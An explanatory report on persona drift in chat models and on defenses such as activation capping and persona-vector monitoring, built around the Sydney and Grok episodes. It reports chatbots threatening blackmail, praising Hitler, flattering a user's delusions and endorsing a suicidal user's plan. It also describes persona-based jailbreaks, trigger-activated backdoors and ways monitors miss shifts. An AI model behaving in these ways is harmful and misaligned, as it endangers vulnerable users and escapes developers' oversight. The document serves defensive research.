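# Steering and activation capping as defenses against persona drift, tested against the Sydney and Grok episodes

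## What is persona drift, and why are Sydney and Grok cited as examples?

Persona drift occurs when a language model moves away from its default character during a conversation, in response to the conversation's content. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chatbots train these models to write as one character, usually a polite and helpful assistant. This character is the model's persona, which consists of the tone of its answers, the values they express and how it describes itself. Training does not fix the persona completely, and in some conversations a model begins to write as a different character, which may flatter a user's delusions or encourage thoughts of suicide.

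Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and in its fellowship program have developed ways to measure and limit this movement inside a model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (August 2025), a post that presents one of these methods to general readers, opens with two notorious chatbot failures.

One example is Sydney, an alter ego of the chatbot built into Microsoft's new Bing search engine. Microsoft released a preview of the search engine in February 2023, and the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, according to iClarified's *Microsoft Announces New AI-Powered Bing and Edge* (2023). As Sydney, the chatbot declared love for users and threatened blackmail.

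The other example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Two months earlier, it had engaged in Holocaust denial, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification", according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

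Anthropic's post groups these cases by symptom with milder ones, such as chatbots that flatter users or make up facts, and attributes them all to developers' poor understanding of where a model's character traits come from. That is a fair reason to do the research, but the post does not examine either episode, and its experiments use two small open models that were not involved in them. Whether Sydney or MechaHitler was persona drift depends on what caused it, and Microsoft and xAI gave quite different explanations.

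### From text predictor to Assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well how passages in a huge body of text continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that good prediction requires modeling the people in the text. Their example is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation has to account for his ambition and her ignorance of it. A model that has learned to continue millions of such passages can simulate many characters, called personas.

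Such a model already works as a crude chatbot. The developer formats the input as a dialogue, with the user's question followed by an empty "Assistant" turn for the model to fill in. One early version, which Marks and colleagues cite, placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the question. The samples make a helpful answer the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

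In post-training, developers use dialogues to adjust the model's weights so that answers they like become more probable and answers they dislike become less so. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) list the usual methods in *The Assistant Axis*: further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. This produces the Assistant, the default persona of a chat model.

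Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines one of a model's existing personas rather than creating a new kind of thing. They are unsure how complete this account is, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the short version of their essay, adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future systems less persona-like. If the account is roughly right, the other characters remain available after post-training, and suitable text can bring them out. Lu and colleagues found some support for this in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The main ways its characters differ were nearly identical before and after post-training. However, they gave both versions the same texts, which would by itself make the results more similar.

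Developers can also shape a chatbot more quickly with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. It may be as short as "Respond as yourself", one of the neutral prompts in Lu and colleagues' experiments, or run to pages of rules about tone and forbidden subjects. Because a system prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, an operator can change it for every user at once without any new training. The model receives the system prompt, the earlier turns of the chat, any documents retrieved by a search and the user's latest message as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and any part of that sequence can influence the answer.

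### Activations, directions and steering

The defenses against persona drift act on activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent each token in its context. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and each layer produces a new activation. In a model of that size, an activation is a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers can look for directions in that space that go with a particular kind of behavior.

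Researchers usually find a direction by subtraction. To obtain a persona vector for a trait such as "evil", Anthropic used an automated pipeline that needs only the trait's name and description. The pipeline generates prompts that elicit evil answers and prompts that elicit the opposite, records the activations in both cases and subtracts one average from the other. Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to a whole character. They had models play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and subtracted the average activation of the fully played roles from that of the default Assistant to get a direction they named the Assistant Axis.

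Suppose, for example, that an activation had three numbers, and that it averaged (5, 6, 2) when the model answered as the Assistant and (2, 2, 2) when it played other characters. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a unit vector, meaning its length is 1. The projection of an activation h on v, written ⟨h, v⟩, measures how far h points along v. We compute it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products.

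- Early in a chat, h = (5, 5, 1), and the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 7.
- Ten turns later, h = (1, 3, 4), and the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3.

The fall from 7 to 3 is movement away from the Assistant. The third number rose from 1 to 4 without affecting the result, because v has a zero in that place. Most of the activation in a real model likewise has no effect on the result. In ordinary chat answers, all the persona directions that Lu and colleagues extracted together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, and they think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answer.

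Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text. Adding 2v to the later activation gives (2.2, 4.6, 4) and raises the projection from 3 to 5. Steering also tests whether a direction has any causal role, since a direction that only correlates with a trait would not change the output. Models that Anthropic steered with the "evil" vector wrote about unethical acts, and those steered with the "sycophancy" vector produced flattery. Lu and colleagues steered Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant while a system prompt told it to be an economist. When asked where it came from, the steered model said it was born in São Paulo, while the unsteered model said Alibaba had developed it.

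Plain steering changes a model's activations at every token, even when nothing has gone wrong, which can make the model less capable. Activation capping corrects an activation only when its projection on the Assistant Axis falls below a set minimum, and preventative steering is applied only during training.

### Four sources of out-of-character behavior

When a chatbot acts out of character, a user cannot tell from its behavior alone whether the cause is the model's weights, the system prompt, text from outside sources or the conversation itself.

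The clearest evidence that changes to a model's weights can alter its persona comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the best-known case, recounted by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and it went on to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues argue that training on an answer strengthens whatever sort of character would give that answer, and someone who plants security holes is probably malicious. A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer implies malice, and the broad misbehavior does not appear. This kind of damage changes the model's default persona rather than moving the model away from it.

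Instructions can produce the same symptom without any change to the model's weights. xAI gave this explanation for the July 2025 episode, calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted by KOST 103.5). The @grok account published the instructions it blamed, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced them. The instructions included not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI had an interest in this explanation, since a bad prompt is easier to fix than a bad model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, judged that training, instructions and the material Grok aggregates had probably all played a part.

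A chatbot takes in outside text when it searches the web or reads other people's posts before answering. Soon after the July episode, for example, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It has none, so within a single turn this harmless question led it to run a search that turned up a viral meme about MechaHitler, according to an xAI statement in MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

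A week after Bing's launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to answers that didn't match the tone Microsoft had designed. The company suspected that very long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone.

In the strict sense, persona drift is a change in a model's persona caused by the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use the term this way to describe a gradual movement away from the personality the provider specified. They cite an earlier study that found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. That study examined personas set by a system prompt and attributed the drift to "attention decay", meaning that the system prompt has less influence as the chat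 grows longer. Lu and colleagues extended the idea of persona drift to the default Assistant, which needs no system prompt.

In the main test, other language models played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Conversations about coding and writing kept the tested models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI moved them far away from it along the axis, in all three tested models and with all three simulated users. The simulated users were not attempting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

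The content of a user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. This complicates the word "drift", because the models' position depended mostly on the message they were answering. They ended up far from the Assistant because of what the conversations had turned to, rather than by sliding away on their own.

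The four sources sometimes overlap. A persona-based jailbreak is a prompt that assigns the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. It arrives in the chat but works like an instruction. Lu and colleagues describe one in which the user's opening message cast Qwen as a broker of inside information. They say the case does not show persona drift, because the projection was low from the start and ordinary how-to questions later raised it. Anthropic's summary of the paper also separates deliberate jailbreaks from "organic" drift. Sources mixed in a different way in July 2025, when Grok's instructions told it to follow the tone of a thread and the hateful content then came from the thread.

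Even so, this report uses the division to judge each defense, because the defenses act at different points. Preventative steering changes the weights during fine-tuning, so it does not counter a bad system prompt that an operator adds later. Monitoring and capping work on activations while the model runs. An activation has no label showing whether a user, a web page or an operator shifted it, so these methods might help with more than drift. They also depend on having a default persona worth returning to, a point Lu and colleagues make when they distinguish constructing a persona from stabilizing it.

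### Why any verdict is counterfactual

All these methods require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers did not have for the models behind Sydney and Grok. OpenAI has not released the weights of its models from that period, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* described GPT-4 as still locked down in early 2025. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported that xAI released Grok 2's weights in August 2025 and that Musk promised Grok 3's in about six months. Grok 3 had come out in February 2025, a few months before the Grok episodes. In February 2026, Musk was still saying that xAI would release its weights, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

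The experiments therefore used other models. Those in Anthropic's post used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the largest their computing budget allowed. They note that none of these is a frontier model or was run with step-by-step reasoning.

Anyone who says that a defense would have stopped Sydney or MechaHitler is therefore assuming that the deployed model contained a direction like the ones in these smaller models, and that whatever pushed it out of character resembled the pushes in the experiments. Decent evidence supports the first assumption. Lu and colleagues found that the main direction of variation ranked roles almost the same way in all three of their models, with correlations above 0.92, although a different company had trained each one. Evidence for the second assumption has to come from transcripts, published prompts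 and the companies' own explanations, and each episode needs a separate argument.

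## How does activation capping work, and what did its tests show?

Activation capping keeps a model's activations above a minimum level along the Assistant Axis. To use it, a developer has to find the axis's direction in that model and set the minimum. Lu and colleagues did both for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also found the axis in Gemma 2 27B but reported no capping results for it. In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the region where its Assistant persona lies. Capping is meant to hold the model there while it runs, without further training.

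### How the researchers found the axis

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to help list 275 roles and to write five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. To sample the default Assistant, the researchers asked the same questions under four neutral system prompts and once with no system prompt, which also gave 1,200 answers.

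A model does not always take on the role that a prompt assigns, so GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether the tested model had played the role in each answer fully, partly while still calling itself an AI, or not at all. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answers, separately for full and partial performances, and dropped any group with fewer than ten answers. This left 377 to 463 averages per model, which they call role vectors.

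To get the Assistant Axis, the researchers did the subtraction at every layer, using only the fully played roles. Subtracting two averages always produces some direction, even if it has little to do with how the model works, so they also ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors alone. This standard method finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and it uses no information about which characters resemble the Assistant. The leading direction still ran from characters like the ghost, the bard and the leviathan at one end to the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the end of this range, 0.03 from the nearest edge on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine directions.

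The leading direction and the Assistant Axis were similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The researchers recommend the subtraction for other models because the leading direction doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release than the one they mainly studied, the leading direction didn't clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest.

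In Qwen, the Assistant end of the axis is associated with being transparent, grounded and flexible, and the far end with being enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. These traits differ in manner at least as much as in morals. The axis separates sober professionals from colorful characters, only some of whom are dangerous.

Part of this contrast predates post-training. The researchers took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been through pre-training. They had these models complete openings such as "My job is to". When the models were steered toward the Assistant, the speaker in their completions was more often a therapist or a consultant and less often someone with a religious calling.

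Steering the finished chat models in the opposite direction made them identify more readily as the characters they were playing. Qwen tended to invent a human life story, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally often. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. For example, Gemma wrote "I am the gavel" when asked who it was while playing a judge.

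### What moved the models in conversation

In the simulated conversations described earlier, therapy-like talk and discussions of AI moved the models far from the Assistant persona, while coding and writing did not. The researchers invented five users for each subject, and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, generated 20 topics per user. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the users, and the tested models had no system prompt.

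Some results departed from the general pattern. Gemma also drifted in some of the writing conversations, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices. Llama drifted furthest in discussions of AI and less in therapy-like conversations. A stressed user was apparently not enough to cause drift. The coding conversations as a group stayed in range, even though one of their topics features a student who is anxious because a homework partner is counting on the result.

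The researchers also grouped the users' messages by meaning and looked at which groups came before the highest and lowest projections. Requests for a checklist, technical questions, edits and practical how-to questions kept the models close to the Assistant. Four kinds of message preceded the lowest projections:

- pressing the model to reflect on how it works, for example by accusing it of "still hedging"
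- demanding that it describe what its experience feels like
- asking for text in a specific authorial voice
- disclosing something painful

For each model, the researchers turned about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others, to these embeddings. The earlier finding came from this regression: a user's latest message largely predicted the model's position on the axis, but not the change from its previous reply.

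This finding fits a model that responds afresh to each message, but it is weaker evidence for that than it seems. The regression pooled all four subjects, and a message about a Python error has little in common with one about machine consciousness. The latest message may therefore predict the position partly because the subjects differ. It would also be expected to predict the change poorly, since the change depends on where the previous reply stood and the latest message contains little information about that. As Lu and colleagues point out, each message grew out of the conversation before it, so the history of a chat could still matter by shaping what the user writes next.

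The simulated users are a bigger weakness. The researchers instructed them to play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior" in another model. The instructions were the same when the subject was coding, so they cannot by themselves explain the gap between subjects, but they are much easier to follow in a conversation about consciousness. People read all the transcripts to check that they seemed natural. The experiment shows that these models can leave the Assistant persona without a jailbreak, but not how often that happens with real users. The researchers call for a study with human participants.

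### Does distance from the Assistant lead to harm?

A model can speak like a bard without doing anything wrong, so the researchers tested whether distance from the Assistant is associated with harmful behavior. They built two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a system prompt assigned one of the 275 roles and the user asked one of ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 openings at varying distances from the Assistant. They followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests, such as one for strategies to carry out a ransomware attack, and recorded how often the model complied.

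The projection in the first turn correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, depending on the model, so distance from the Assistant accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The character also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied more often.

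Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it only sometimes did. If this holds generally, a minimum projection is a sensible precaution because it keeps the model where harmful answers are rare. It will also push angels and other harmless characters toward the Assistant end, since their projections can be as low as those of demons.

All the roles in this experiment came from system prompts, so it tested whether assigned characters comply with harmful requests. It did not test whether a model that drifts by itself becomes harmful. There is much less evidence on that, and it comes from a few individual conversations.

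The researchers had already shown that steering the models along the axis changes how often they give harmful answers. They used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks from a published collection, each pairing a system prompt for a villainous character with a question that invites a harmful answer. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the villainous character. Constant steering toward the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, and steering away from it increased them slightly.

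Most of the steered answers were not refusals. Llama, cast as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it. Qwen's steered answer in another published example is less reassuring. Cast as the head of a trafficking ring and asked how to identify targets, it gave bland recruitment advice, including ways to "identify individuals who may be vulnerable". That is far better than the unsteered answer, but it reads as though the model had misunderstood the question.

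DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judged which answers were harmful. It agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers. Its instructions focused on whether an answer contained enough information for a person to use, a standard that works well for forged documents or malware but less well for a chatbot that insults people or declares its love for them.

### The capping rule

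In Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research for general readers, the company presents capping as a way to avoid the loss of capability that constant steering risks. Capping makes the size of the push depend on the activation. In symbols, the rule is:

h′ = h + v · max(τ − ⟨h, v⟩, 0)

As before, h is the activation, v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. The developer chooses the minimum, τ (tau), and "max" means the larger of the two values in the parentheses. Lu and colleagues write the rule in an equivalent form, with a minus sign and "min".

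Suppose that τ = 5 and that v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), as in the earlier example.

- An activation of (2, 1, 4) has a projection of 2, which is 3 short of the minimum. The rule adds 3v, or (1.8, 2.4, 0), and the result is (3.8, 3.4, 4), whose projection is exactly 5.
- An activation of (5, 5, 1) has a projection of 7. The difference τ − ⟨h, v⟩ is −2, the larger of −2 and 0 is 0, and the activation stays as it was.

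Constant steering by 3v would have raised the second projection from 7 to 10 for no good reason.

The rule changes only the part of an activation that lies along v, so a capped model can go on discussing the same subject and can even keep the name of the character it is playing. The change depends only on the current activation, not on how the conversation got there, so the rule works the same way on a sudden jailbreak and on gradual drift.

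### Choosing the layers and the threshold

Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped several neighboring layers at once. They don't explain why one layer wasn't enough, but a plausible reason is that each layer adds to a running total, so later layers can restore what an earlier correction removed.

They searched for good settings by trial. They varied the depth of the capped layers, the number of layers (4, 8 or 16 in Qwen, and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama) and the threshold. For each combination, they measured the reduction in harmful answers to jailbreaks and the change in scores on four capability benchmarks, and looked for the best compromise. The settings they chose were:

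| Model | Capped layers | Total layers | Share of layers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53 | 64 | 12.5% | 25th percentile |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71 | 80 | 20% | 25th percentile |

The percentile refers to a pool of 912,000 answers for each model, which combined answers from the default Assistant with many more in which the model played a role or displayed a trait. The researchers ranked these answers by projection and tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They report that the default Assistant's average answer lay at about the 25th percentile, so the 25th-percentile threshold is close to the Assistant's typical value.

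This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where a higher projection means a more Assistant-like model. The Assistant should then rank high in a pool made up mostly of other characters. An average at the 25th percentile would mean that about three quarters of the pool was more Assistant-like than the Assistant. That might be true of some answers displaying traits such as calmness, but it is unlikely to be true of three quarters of the pool.

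The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted percentiles along a reversed axis, with the Assistant at the low end. The threshold would then be a ceiling on movement away from the Assistant, which fits the word "cap" better than a floor would. The 25th percentile on the reversed axis is the 75th on the paper's axis.

An appendix offers some support for this reading. When the researchers capped activations along the leading principal component instead of the Assistant Axis, they described the 1st percentile as a stricter threshold than the 25th. The 1st percentile would be the strictest of their thresholds if it were a ceiling, but the loosest if it were a floor, since only one answer in a hundred falls below it. However, a principal component has no natural positive end, so they may have oriented it differently from the axis. The reversed axis is only an inference from the paper's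 wording, but the convention can be confirmed in the researchers' released code.

A developer who takes the text literally and sets a floor at the 25th percentile will correct only the quarter of the pool least like the Assistant, leaving much of the role-play alone. On the reversed reading, the cap corrects about three quarters of the pool. The published reductions in harm presumably come from whichever version the researchers ran, and the other version might perform quite differently.

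If the threshold is close to the Assistant's own average, about half of the Assistant's ordinary output would fall on the wrong side of it and receive a correction, though usually a small one. This fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that capping can "leave most behavior untouched". But the benchmark scores hardly changed at these settings, which suggests that small corrections to normal answers do little damage.

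### Results on jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues report that capping, with the chosen settings, reduced the rate of harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Anthropic gives the figure as roughly 50% and does not explain the difference.

Both are relative reductions, so many jailbreaks still succeeded. If the uncapped models gave harmful answers at the rates measured earlier, between 65.3% and 88.5%, a 60% reduction would leave about 26% to 35%, and a 50% reduction about 33% to 44%. Both ranges are far above the 0.5% to 4.5% that the researchers measured without a jailbreak. Capping made these attacks much less reliable, but an attacker who can try several villainous characters would probably still find one that works.

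The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings on the same prompts they used to report the result. In the caption to their main chart, they describe the setting as one "selected for reducing jailbreaks by 60% while preserving capabilities". They do not describe a separate set of jailbreaks held back for a final test. Picking the best of many settings and reporting its score on the same data makes the score higher than it would be on new data.

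Chance alone probably exaggerates the measured effect only slightly. With 1,100 prompts, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so chance would improve the best result among several dozen settings by only a few points. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because many of the prompts share a character or a category of harm. An effect that removes more than half of the harmful answers would still remain after allowing for these errors.

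It is less clear how well the settings work against other kinds of attack. All the prompts came from one collection and assigned the model a character likely to comply. Capping should do best against this kind of attack, because the Assistant Axis is a contrast between the Assistant and assigned characters. The result provides little evidence about attacks that leave the Assistant persona in place, such as a harmful request disguised as a routine technical question.

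In both models, capping along the leading principal component, which is similar to the Assistant Axis, reduced harmful answers less than capping along the axis itself. This supports the researchers' choice to define the axis by subtraction. It also suggests that a developer who estimates the axis carelessly will get less protection.

### The replayed conversations

The jailbreak figures don't cover longer conversations that gradually go wrong. For these, the researchers present four case studies, in which a person or another language model played the user. They replayed each conversation with capping switched on, sending the same user messages in the same order and letting the capped model write new replies.

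In one case, the insider-trading jailbreak mentioned earlier, Qwen played an information broker. Without capping, it consistently answered unethical questions until the how-to questions had brought it back toward the Assistant. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused from the start.

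In the case on delusions, a user came to believe they were awakening a conscious mind in Qwen. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user kept pushing, its projection fell and its replies became more flattering. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, it answered, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". The capped model discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way and steered the user toward healthier behavior. Lu and colleagues object that the original replies came from flattery, but they do not think a model should flatly deny any possibility of subjective experience.

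In a third conversation, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen presented itself as the one companion who would always listen. It went along with the user's plan to live off-grid, promised to be with them "forever" and missed a possible reference to suicide. With activation capping, Qwen was still supportive but encouraged contact with other people.

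In the last and most serious case, a user became attached to Llama, which at first described itself as there to help and later claimed a special relationship with them. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and failed to recognize an emergency. The capped model identified the same messages as signs of severe distress. The researchers consider the original replies clearly inappropriate, but they do not claim that the capped model's were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

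The insider-trading case also provides some indirect evidence that capping changed the model's replies and not just its activations. The researchers measured the projection at the middle layer, around layer 32 in Qwen, and applied the cap at layers 46 to 53. A model computes its layers in order, so a correction at layer 46 cannot affect layer 32 for the same token. Capping can change the projection at the middle layer only by changing the text the model processes, which includes its own earlier words. The initial drop in the projection disappeared under capping, so the replies must have become more Assistant-like.

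The four conversations demonstrate capping but do not measure how well it works. The researchers chose them because they had gone badly, and language models usually generate text with some randomness, so these conversations may well turn out better on a second attempt even without a cap. A fair comparison would replay each conversation many times with and without the cap, and the researchers do not describe doing this. They also used the case studies to confirm their choice of settings, so the conversations are not entirely independent tests of those settings.

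One problem with replaying fixed messages is that the user cannot react to what the capped model writes. In the case on delusions, the user's later messages were replies to a model that agreed with everything. This makes the test harder in one way, since the user goes on escalating however sensible the advice is. It also makes the test easier, because a real person who wants agreement and gets caution will try a different approach, which doesn't happen in a replay. The researchers say only that reusing the messages "did not dramatically disrupt the flow of the conversation".

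No one in the published case studies argued with the capped model's actual replies, but users of a public demonstration can. Anthropic built the demonstration with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models. Users can chat with a standard model and a capped one while watching the projection.

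## Can monitoring persona directions give warning before a model misbehaves?

Monitoring uses the same kind of projection as activation capping but doesn't change the activations. A developer sets an alarm to go off when the projection crosses a threshold. The Assistant Axis could be used for this, but both harmless and dangerous characters can produce a low projection. Persona vectors are more specific because a developer makes each one for a single trait.

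### How to make a persona vector

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied Anthropic's method to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and describe each step:

1. Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts for each trait. For empathy, one prompt asked for compassion and its opposite asked for detachment.
2. Haiku also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
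3. Llama answered every question under all ten prompts, which gave 400 answers.
4. GPT-4.1 mini rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the trait. The researchers kept answers to encouraging prompts that scored above 50 and answers to discouraging prompts that scored below 50.
5. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and then over all the kept answers in each group. The persona vector is the first group's average minus the second's.

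The rating step removes answers in which the model ignored its instructions. Models do this more often when the trait is harmful, because safety training makes them refuse to act it out. Karny and colleagues suspect that these refusals left fewer usable examples for harmful traits and made those vectors less accurate.

Subtraction always produces some direction, so the result needs checking. Lu and colleagues ran the pipeline on 240 traits and kept only those whose encouraged and discouraged answers clearly differed. Steering is a stricter check. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tests 53 traits by adding each vector at five strengths to see how the model's behavior changes.

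### What Anthropic's monitoring test found

Anthropic tested monitoring with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to strongly encouraging it. The researchers combined these prompts with different user questions, measured the projection of the model's activations onto the trait's persona vector before each answer, and compared it with the answer. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the projection was higher when the model went on to show the trait.

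In the test, the reading came before the response. A model processes the whole prompt before it produces its first word, so its activations at that point reflect much of what will shape the answer. A monitor could therefore stop a bad answer from reaching the user. But the warning covers only the next answer. The test doesn't show that a reading can predict what a model will do ten turns later.

The test was also fairly easy, because anyone who reads a system prompt that asks for malice can predict malice without looking at activations. Monitoring is more useful when a prompt's effect is hard to foresee, and Karny and colleagues found some evidence that this is common. They asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and guess which traits it would produce. The guesses differed from the activation readings on 11 of the 15 analyzable traits. But this comparison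 assumes the readings were correct, and the people may have been right about how the chatbots would behave.

### Why slight shifts are harder to detect

A strong system prompt moves the projection a long way, but a slight shift can be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between messages. Karny and colleagues had Haiku write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five strengths, and calculated how much of the variation in the projections the intended strength explained. It explained 73% to 90% for toxicity, empathy and three other traits, a little over half for sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination.

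These percentages show how far the readings for prompts of different strengths overlap. If the reading rises by the same amount at each level and the scatter is equally wide at all levels, the weakest and strongest sycophancy prompts would differ by about 3.2 standard deviations of the scatter, so a monitor would rarely confuse them. Prompts one level apart would differ by only 0.8, and many would appear in the wrong order. For hallucination, the corresponding figures are 2.0 and 0.5. These estimates are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the layer that best fitted these same prompts.

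Prompt features unrelated to persona also affect the readings. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts gave larger readings than longer ones with the same meaning. In a conversation, the length and subject of the messages change from turn to turn. A model's position on the Assistant Axis depends so much on the latest message that a sudden drop may only mean the user has changed the subject.

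Gradual change also makes it hard to choose a baseline. A monitor can learn what is normal from the first few turns, but the change may already have begun. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) documents this problem for declines in performance rather than changes of persona. In one replay, with thresholds set to keep false alarms near 5%, the best monitor caught 6.7% of the shifts. The decline began at the first turn, so the baseline already included it. In simulated data, one monitor caught a shift of 0.3 within three turns in 45% of cases and a shift of 0.5 in nearly all of them.

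A direction's meaning can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones until a user declared "opposite day" and the conversation supplied a couple of reversed answers. After that, false answers scored as true. The researchers then fitted a new direction that withstood this trick and replayed a conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious. It still worked for basic science, but it reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

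They did not test persona vectors, so an "evil" vector may be more stable. But talk about machine consciousness also moved Lu and colleagues' models furthest, or nearly furthest, from the Assistant. A developer who has checked a vector only on opening messages should check it again on long conversations about this topic.

### Traits that stay hidden until something triggers them

A low reading on a persona direction does not show that a model lacks the trait. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models to become malicious only when a prompt began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO". The training data contained 500 malicious answers to prompts with the trigger and 500 ordinary answers to prompts without it.

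In their Qwen 2.5 14B model, the projection on the "evil" vector stayed near its baseline until the trigger appeared, then rose sharply along with the evil behavior. A developer who checked this projection before release without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Behavioral tests without the trigger would also have missed the evil behavior, since the model refused 97% of malicious requests. With the trigger and a prompt suited to the evil character, it gave usable harmful answers to 95% of such requests.

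A monitor that runs during every conversation might catch such a character when it appears. Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the evil answer itself, so their results don't show whether a monitor could detect the character before it answers. They also describe this evidence as correlational.

### Risk is easier to detect than wrongdoing

High readings can mislead as well. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) studied probes, formulas that turn a model's activations into a score. He built his main probes much like persona vectors, by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In five open models, these probes separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly on standard test sets.

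He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For example, a request to analyze a malicious program for an authorized investigation uses much of the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for an attack. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. More complex probes trained on the same data flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

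Schwarz concludes that such probes detect risk but cannot account for context. The problem seems to lie in how he trained them rather than in the activations, because classifiers he trained on the matched pairs separated harmful from legitimate requests well in all three models he tried.

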